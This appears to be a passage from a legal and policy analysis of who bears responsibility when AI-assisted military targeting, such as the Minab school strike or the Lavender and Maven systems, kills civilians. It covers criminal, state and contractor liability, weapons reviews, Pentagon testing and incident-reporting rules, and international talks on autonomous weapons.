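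The choice of crime matters because the Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The protocol has one, but it applies only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be excessive, and neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol. The mission therefore has to rely on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The Red Cross lists indiscriminate attacks that harm civilians among customary war crimes, though lawyers disagree about what a defendant must have known.

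Even some critics of the war were dissatisfied with the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) finds the mission's analysis unconvincing but does not doubt that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

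A finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" requires much less proof than a conviction. At the ICC, judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The mission acknowledged that the United States had not replied to its requests for information and that it did not have the full results of the Pentagon's inquiry. Nobody cross-examined its witnesses in court. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases, although a court could eventually use its material.

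The American government dismissed the report without answering it in detail. A White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of decades of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to DT Next's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In June, President Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That would be a good defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but not to a charge of recklessness or a claim that the state failed to verify its target.

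### Commanders and known error rates

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for it directly. Command responsibility covers a different situation, in which subordinates commit crimes and the commander fails to stop or punish them. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that:

1. The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crimes.
2. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them.
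3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have someone investigate them.

The protocol is slightly more favourable to commanders, since its test is whether they had information that should have enabled them to reach that conclusion. The Rome Statute also protects civilian superiors more than military ones, because civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

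An AI error usually defeats a case against a commander at the start, because there may be no crime by a subordinate. If the analyst, the reviewer and the approving officer all made honest mistakes, the commander had no crime to prevent. The software's error is not such a crime, since a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a war crime. Knowing a model's error rate is therefore different from knowing that staff are committing crimes. It would count for more if the commander also knew that staff were deliberately approving targets they believed to be civilian.

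The error rate matters more to the commander's direct responsibility. Suppose a commander knows that 10% of the people on a list are civilians and orders attacks on 100 people from the list without further checks. The chance that all 100 are legitimate targets is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The commander can be virtually certain that the attacks will hit at least one civilian, but the chance that any particular person on the list is a civilian is only 10%.

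Whether this counts as knowledge depends on whether a court considers the campaign or the single strike. The Rome Statute's rules on attacks point towards the single strike, which helps the defence. Courts also have a good reason not to rely on the campaign total, because almost any commander in a large war can predict that mistakes will occur. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, a commander who orders 1,000 strikes has about a 63% chance of at least one mistake. A fairer test is whether the commander knew of a practical check that would have removed many of the errors and chose to skip it.

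If the officers' account of Lavender is true, which the Israeli military disputes, the commander who let staff adopt the system's lists without examining them knew of an error rate of about 10% and removed the main check on it. Prosecutors would still have to show what the army had counted as an error, and that the commander had no reason to expect a later check to catch the mistakes.

### The state's duty to verify

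Attributing a strike to a state is usually simple, because states are responsible for what their armed forces do, and an officer who follows a program's recommendation is still acting for the state. A government can't avoid this responsibility by blaming a supplier's model. The protocol also requires a warring party that violates the rules to pay compensation where the case demands it. A 1907 treaty, which the United States has ratified, imposes the same duty.

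The hard part is proving that the state failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that feasibility depends on the time, information and technical means available. It also cites a report to the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which said that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and ensure that staff use the available technical means to identify targets. Under that standard, a state that defends itself by citing the 43 seconds an officer had must also explain why it allowed so little time to check a fixed building that it could have checked months earlier.

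When there is doubt about the use of a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the protocol requires an attacker to presume that the use is civilian. Orenstein argues in Just Security that a working school in session falls squarely within this presumption. But if a database entry wrongly labels the school "Guard facility", a reviewer who sees no sign of children has no obvious reason to apply the presumption. The same error can also undermine the proportionality assessment. In Orenstein's account, a planner who thinks a building is an empty military site may calculate that an attack would harm few civilians, and the calculation will look correct on paper.

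Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law. The United States judges commanders by the information they had at the time. This approach goes back partly to 1948, when an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had sincerely but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow his retreat. On this view, a state that takes every feasible precaution and still hits a school has not broken the law. Other lawyers hold that attacking a civilian building breaks the law whatever the attacker believed, and that the mistake matters only in deciding whether to punish someone.

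The dispute matters most when the attacker was careful, because a state that verified a target inadequately has broken a separate duty on either view. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right, given the satellite images and the analyst's remark from 2019. The remark counts more against the state than against an officer, because a government that failed to pass it on can hardly rely on its staff's ignorance of it.

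Reparation can include money, an apology and guarantees that the violation will not happen again. For a database error, such a guarantee may be the most valuable of these, because it would require the state to correct similar entries and connect the tools that hold contrary evidence. The UN mission called for full compensation from both the United States and Iran. According to Yeni Şafak's *UN mission finds 'reasonable grounds' for US war crimes in Iran*, it also urged other countries to pursue accountability through universal jurisdiction.

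Iran has little chance of forcing the United States to pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both consent. A 1955 treaty let Iran bring some claims there until the United States ended the treaty in 2019. Families who sue on their own have even less chance, because foreign courts generally grant states immunity for military acts. In the United States, the main law that allows people to sue the government excludes claims that arise abroad or from wartime combat.

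The Vincennes case shows how such a claim might end. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice after the American warship shot down its airliner in 1988. In a 1996 settlement, the United States did not accept legal responsibility but agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, or about $249,000 each. After the Kunduz strike, the American military offered about $6,000 for each person killed.

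### Developers and data suppliers

A civil suit against a company is more realistic than a prosecution at the ICC. The ICC can try only people, and it can normally convict an engineer of helping with a crime only if the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating it. An annotator who carelessly labels a bus as a launcher has no such purpose. In a civil suit, families would argue that a defective product or negligent work caused the deaths. A company is an attractive defendant because it may have money and an office in a country with working courts.

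Remoteness is the obvious obstacle to holding the contractor liable. In the bus-yard example, a training run, a detection, an intelligence record, a brief and a commander's decision came between the contractor's mistaken labels and the strike. The contractor would argue that the army should have caught the error at one of those steps. The victims' families could answer that human review was an expected part of using the product, and that the contractor should have foreseen that reviewers would be hurried. Retraining the model with corrected labels could help the families prove that the mistaken labels caused the misidentification.

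The public evidence on Minab suggests that the fault lies in a government database. If so, the families have a much weaker case against the supplier, unless it had promised to warn users about old records.

American law then gives military suppliers several further protections. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter with an allegedly defective escape hatch, the Supreme Court set out the government-contractor defence. It protects a supplier from a claim about a design defect if:

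- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

These conditions are easier to apply to a helicopter hatch than to a neural network. A ministry can require a model to find 90% of launchers, but it does not specify the millions of parameters that determine which objects the model identifies as launchers. If the contract required correct labels and 300 of the 2,000 images in a batch were labelled wrongly, the data did not conform, and the defence should fail. If the ministry examined the dataset and accepted its known gaps, the supplier's case is much stronger. The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so the defence gives companies little incentive to look hard for weaknesses in their models.

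A supplier that cannot use this defence may still have another. The exclusion for wartime combat protects the government, but American courts have extended it to contractors. Some of the Vincennes victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force in combat, even if it does so by mistake. That reasoning applies almost exactly to a family suing over a faulty targeting model. The argument for protecting a company is weakest when the company broke the military's instructions, an issue that reached the Supreme Court in 2025 in *Hencely v. Fluor*.

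Secrecy can end even a case that overcomes these obstacles. In 1987, Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark. Relatives sued the makers of the ship's Phalanx gun, which was supposed to shoot down incoming missiles. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of one such suit because the facts needed to decide it were state secrets. Iranian or Somali families seeking a training dataset would probably do no better than these American families did.

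### Proposed remedies

A war crime of recklessness would cover an officer who recognises a serious risk of hitting civilians and approves the strike without making an available check. Jens David Ohlin, in *Targeting and the Concept of Intent* (2013), argues for a separate crime and against stretching "intentionally" to include recklessness. Every commander who accepts some collateral damage knowingly risks civilian lives. If taking that risk counted as intending to attack civilians, the rule against direct attacks would override the proportionality rule, which allows some foreseen harm.

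A separate crime of failing to verify a target would avoid that confusion. But it would still require awareness of the risk, so an officer who sincerely trusted an inaccurate brief would not be guilty. It might also encourage officers to avoid learning error rates, unless the law treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. And it would bind only the states that accepted it.

In *War Torts* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that states should pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which someone must pay compensation. She compares armed conflict to dangerous civilian activities, such as blasting, whose operators pay for damage even if they were careful. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite is similarly liable for damage the satellite does on the ground, with no need to prove fault.

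War torts would work well for cases like the bus yard and Minab. Families would not have to prove what an officer knew, obtain a model's training data or settle whether a mistake was reasonable. The state would pay for its software's errors as it does for its staff's, which would give it a reason to demand better data from suppliers. War torts would also cover deaths for which nobody is to blame, which criminal law rightly does not punish.

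Families would still have to prove that the state carried out the attack and that the victims were civilians. The United States denies attacking the sports centre at Lamerd, and it rejected the claim of the farm labourer whose vehicle it hit near Barisha. An independent commission would have to decide such disputes, and it would need access to strike records. Payment may also be a weak deterrent. At the Vincennes rate, compensation for 156 deaths at Minab would be about $39 million, a small sum for the American military. A government might treat such payments as a cost of working quickly, so Crootof's proposal should supplement criminal law, not replace it. An enemy could also place civilians near its forces to increase the compensation the attacker owes.

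A compensation fund could pay families before anyone settles who was at fault. The largest precedent is the UN Compensation Commission, which paid about $52 billion for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. It worked because the UN Security Council took the money from Iraq's oil revenue after Iraq had lost the war. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution to set up a similar fund. A voluntary national fund is more likely, but the government that caused the harm would decide who qualifies.

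A ministry could address bad training data through a supplier warranty, in which the contractor promises that no more than 1% of launcher labels are wrong and agrees to pay for retraining if more are. In the faulty batch, where 15% were wrong, a random sample of 300 images would contain about 45 errors, so a breach would be easy to prove. The contract could also require payments into a fund for victims, who otherwise get nothing when a contractor compensates a ministry. Smaller companies might be unable to afford insurance against these payments. A warranty on training data would not have helped in Minab. There, the ministry would have needed a warranty on how the software handled old intelligence records, and its own staff would have had to keep those records correct.

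### The case for enforcing existing law

Some lawyers see little need for new rules. They argue that the law already requires states to verify targets and compensate victims, and lets armies punish officers who neglect their duties. In their view, what's missing is an investigator with access to the evidence and a government willing to act on the findings. A new treaty would not help much if the government could still withhold the investigation's report. Orenstein says the law also requires a thorough, independent and publicly disclosed investigation into Minab.

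This argument is largely convincing for Minab. The American duty to verify the target does not depend on any unsettled theory about AI, and the public evidence already suggests a breach. Releasing the inquiry's findings would do more to establish individual responsibility than creating a new crime, which could not apply to a past strike.

The argument is weaker for two groups of victims. Those harmed by an unavoidable error have no claim under existing law if the attacker took every feasible precaution. The combat exclusion may block suits by those harmed by a supplier's careless work, even if they have perfect evidence. Better investigation cannot help either group without a right to compensation. The table lists what each kind of case would need, based on records that a competent investigation should be able to obtain.

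| Defendant | Legal test | Evidence usually missing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute; recklessness on the wider reading of "wilfully"; neglect of duty under military law | What the officer opened, what warnings appeared, and what the officer knew about the error rate | Court-martial or discipline; a separate crime of recklessness |
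| Commander | Direct responsibility for an unlawful order, or failure to stop subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about | Test results sent to the commander, refused requests for checks, and orders setting deadlines and staffing | Prosecution for the commander's own orders; discipline for removing checks |
| State | Failure to do everything feasible to verify the target, or another breach by its forces | The record's edit history, image dates and the full inquiry report | Compensation and corrected databases; war torts where nobody was at fault |
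| Developer or data supplier | A defect or negligence that caused the harm, with no government-contractor or combat defence | The contract, training labels, known test failures and warnings to the military | Warranties that the ministry can enforce, with payments to victims |

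## What rules require before and after use

Courts and compensation funds deal with mistaken strikes after they happen. Some rules require legal review, senior approval and testing to catch faults earlier, and others require incident reports to stop faults recurring. Governments wrote most of these rules for weapons, so it is often unclear whether they cover software that only recommends targets.

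### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre do this. No international body checks the results, and governments rarely publish them. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974.

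Reviewers judge a weapon by its expected use. They ask, among other things, whether troops can direct it at a specific military objective, which for a recognition model depends on its error rates. Those rates can differ between regions, as they did for the launcher model. Because the article refers to "some or all circumstances", reviewers can approve a model for one region or camera angle and refuse it for another, but only if the testers give them separate error rates for each.

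A government can argue that a decision-support system is not a weapon because it fires nothing. But the phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader, and the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that Article 36 reviews should cover some decision-support systems. The practical objection is that maps and radios also influence attacks, and a small legal office could not review them all. A reasonable compromise would be to review any software that identifies, describes or ranks particular targets, which would include Maven and Lavender. Reviewers would not have found the wrong entry for the school in Minab, but they could have asked whether Maven warned its users about old records.

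Article 36 does not mention retraining. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed one. Taken literally, the guide would require 52 reviews a year for a model retrained weekly. The first review could instead specify which changes are acceptable without another full review. Teaching the model to recognise a launcher's new paint might need only a check that its error rates had not risen on an independent test set. Adding people as a class of target, or moving the model to a new region, would need a full review.

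### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public text dates from January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Arms Control Association notes that this standard has never been clearly defined.

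The standard does not require a person to approve each target. Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that it concerns broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could study an area, decide to send the weapon there and let it choose its own targets.

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The deputy defense secretary can waive this process for an urgent military need. The 2026 defense law requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik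 and colleagues point out that the law does not require a further notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

The directive is stricter than Article 36 about updates. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon must be retested if its operation changes, for example through machine learning. This requirement applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover Maven.

The White House ordered a rewrite of the directive in June, but no new text appears to be public yet. An earlier law requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so lawmakers may learn of a new text before the public does.

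### Operational testing

In operational testing, ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions. Each American service has its own agency to run these tests. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the agencies' work and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office's independence is useful because a service that wants a new system has a reason to choose an easy test, such as one in which half the vehicles are launchers.

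In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that its work duplicated testing elsewhere in the department. The services still run their own tests, so the cut mainly reduces the number of people who can challenge those tests. The Arms Control Association reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The Senate's draft defence bill, however, would expand the office's duties to include ensuring that autonomous and AI systems work as expected against enemies who adapt.

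The Pentagon is also changing what counts as proof that a system works. Hegseth began Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes its leaders as saying that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in quantity. Combat tests systems under real conditions but rarely produces a reliable record of what each target was, so a drone that destroys 50 vehicles may look successful even if some of them were civilian buses.

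Project Agincourt is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the Senate's draft would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. The command would then judge the weapons it exists to promote, and a much smaller central office would check its work.

In the 2026 defence law, Congress separately ordered the Pentagon to assess its AI. A team must write a standard assessment framework by June 2027, and the department must use it to assess every major AI system by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so Maven should qualify, but a specialised model that 40 analysts use to nominate targets might not. The law sets no minimum score, so the department will decide how accurate a system must be.

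### Reporting failures

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 that the House of Representatives passed in July would create a programme for reporting AI failures across the Pentagon. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls it the first of its kind and finds some of the details vague. The fullest public description is a subcommittee draft from May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Under that draft:

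1. Staff must promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to a designated official. Incidents include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, serious loss of performance and near misses.
2. The official decides whether each one needs a local response, a response by the programme concerned or a department-wide response.
3. For a department-wide problem, someone must write a plan to correct it, and the department must confirm that any fixes in the plan are in place before the system stays in use.
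4. The department reports the number of incidents and the main trends to Congress each year from 2027 to 2031, in an unclassified report that may have a secret annex.

The programme would suit the invented case of batch 17, the mislabelled training images. Whoever found the errors would have to report them, and the official could warn every command that used a model trained on the batch.

Minab is a harder case because Maven apparently retrieved a stored classification as designed, so the Pentagon could say that no AI system had caused the harm. But the draft also covers any "systemic issue" in an AI system "or related component", which might include a database full of old entries. Congress could settle this by defining an AI system to include the records it uses.

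The draft protects people who report problems in good faith, but only from punishment based on "that report alone". An analyst who reports their own mistake could still be disciplined if investigators find other evidence of it. The protection should still encourage reports that nobody would otherwise make, especially of near misses, which leave no damage to prompt questions.

### Other proposals on targeting

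The House committee also wants the Pentagon to extend its policy on autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets or helps staff choose weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". He says conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but expects it to be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly as the software improves.

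The House draft leaves most of the details to the Pentagon, which would have a year to write the new policy. The policy would have to include procedures for fielding systems quickly after material changes to their "software, models, data". That could mean a short, well-designed check after retraining, or hardly any check. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the policy would also have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force.

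The Senate's draft is more specific. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a provision by Senator Mark Kelly would write the 2023 policy into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Operators would have to be able to supervise systems, intervene and take manual control. The draft would also create a repository for data on failures and near misses.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would place the strictest conditions on software like Maven. It classes recommending targets for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system under realistic conditions, completed a legal review and documented the system's known limitations. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using each category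 of system, and name the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, it could instead notify Congress up to 48 hours after first use.

These measures differ considerably in what they require about training data and decision logs:

| Measure | Status | Origin of training data | Decision logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assessments under the 2026 defence law | In force, framework due in June 2027 | The framework must cover "development documentation" | None specified |
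| AI security framework under the same law | In force | The framework must cover data poisoning | None specified |
| House draft for fiscal 2027 | Under negotiation | No specific duty | "Appropriate" auditability and traceability, and access to relevant logs |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Under negotiation | No reported duty | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Gillibrand's bill | Referred to committee in June | Not among the conditions for use, though poisoning counts as an incident | Logging and record retention before first use |

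None of these measures clearly requires a supplier to record where each training image came from and who labelled it. With the records described in the Senate draft, an investigator could probably establish what a system recommended and on what evidence, but might be unable to trace an error to a particular batch of training images, such as batch 17. The House's reporting programme gives officials access to logs but doesn't require anyone to keep them.

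All three proposals for fiscal 2027 could still fail. The House passed its bill narrowly, mostly along party lines. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that House leaders also tied the bill to a disputed voter identification measure. MeriTalk reports that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version on 14 July, citing the war with Iran and the cost.

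Negotiators were still working on a joint text on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicts that Congress will settle the bill and defence spending at the same time. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, lawmakers must start again with new bills. Legal 500 reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

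### The Geneva conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an international instrument on these weapons. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference used "develop" instead.

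The convention works by consensus, which lets a few countries block what most countries want. A UN committee resolution in October called for negotiations on an instrument, and Anews reports that 163 states backed the resolution. More than 95 countries supported a treaty at the conference, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

Supporters of a treaty argue that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The Red Cross says this makes it hard to follow the rules that protect civilians. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The UN human rights office adds that without a ban, weapons that target people could become increasingly easy for armed groups and criminals to get.

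Opponents reply that the law of armed conflict already applies to these weapons and is adequate. American officials have also long argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate, so a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. A ban would also be hard to verify. Two drones may look identical while only one has software that lets it attack by itself, so inspectors could not count autonomous weapons as they count missiles.

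A treaty that the main military powers refuse to join would directly bind few of the countries most likely to use such weapons. Supporters of a treaty often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which many armies obeyed even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But several of Russia's neighbours have left that treaty since 2025 because they feared an invasion, so such bans can weaken when war seems close. Supporters could still take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

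The claim that existing law is adequate is strongest for general duties, such as attacking only military objectives. Existing law contains very little on how to test a model or what to log, so binding rules would add the most on those subjects.

The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. In their 2019 guiding principles, they insisted on human accountability through a responsible chain of command, and called for risk assessments during design and testing and for safeguards against false data. A 2025 draft of the elements added measures against unintended bias in AI and automation bias among operators. Both texts treat data and testing in general terms, without setting an error rate or requiring a record of where training data came from. The wording agreed in 2026 may be more detailed.

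Software that only recommends targets appears to fall outside the experts' work, which concerns autonomous weapons. An instrument limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven or Lavender, even if every country joined it, because people approve their recommended targets.

### Non-binding declarations

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is voluntary and covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. Endorsing states agree to conduct legal reviews, reduce unintended bias, train staff to avoid automation bias and test systems throughout their lifetimes. They also agree that the relevant defence staff should be able to audit a system's data sources, a clearer commitment on training data than anything in the fiscal 2027 drafts.

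The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also include companies and researchers. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its list of principles, and the United States and China did not sign.

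Governments can agree on these texts more easily than on a treaty because nobody inspects the signatories, and a state that ignores its commitments faces no formal penalty. Officials inside a defence ministry can still use the texts to argue for paying for an audit, and allies can use them as a common list of questions to ask before they share a system. Requiring each state to publish how many legal reviews and audits it had completed would make the texts considerably stronger without revealing secret data.
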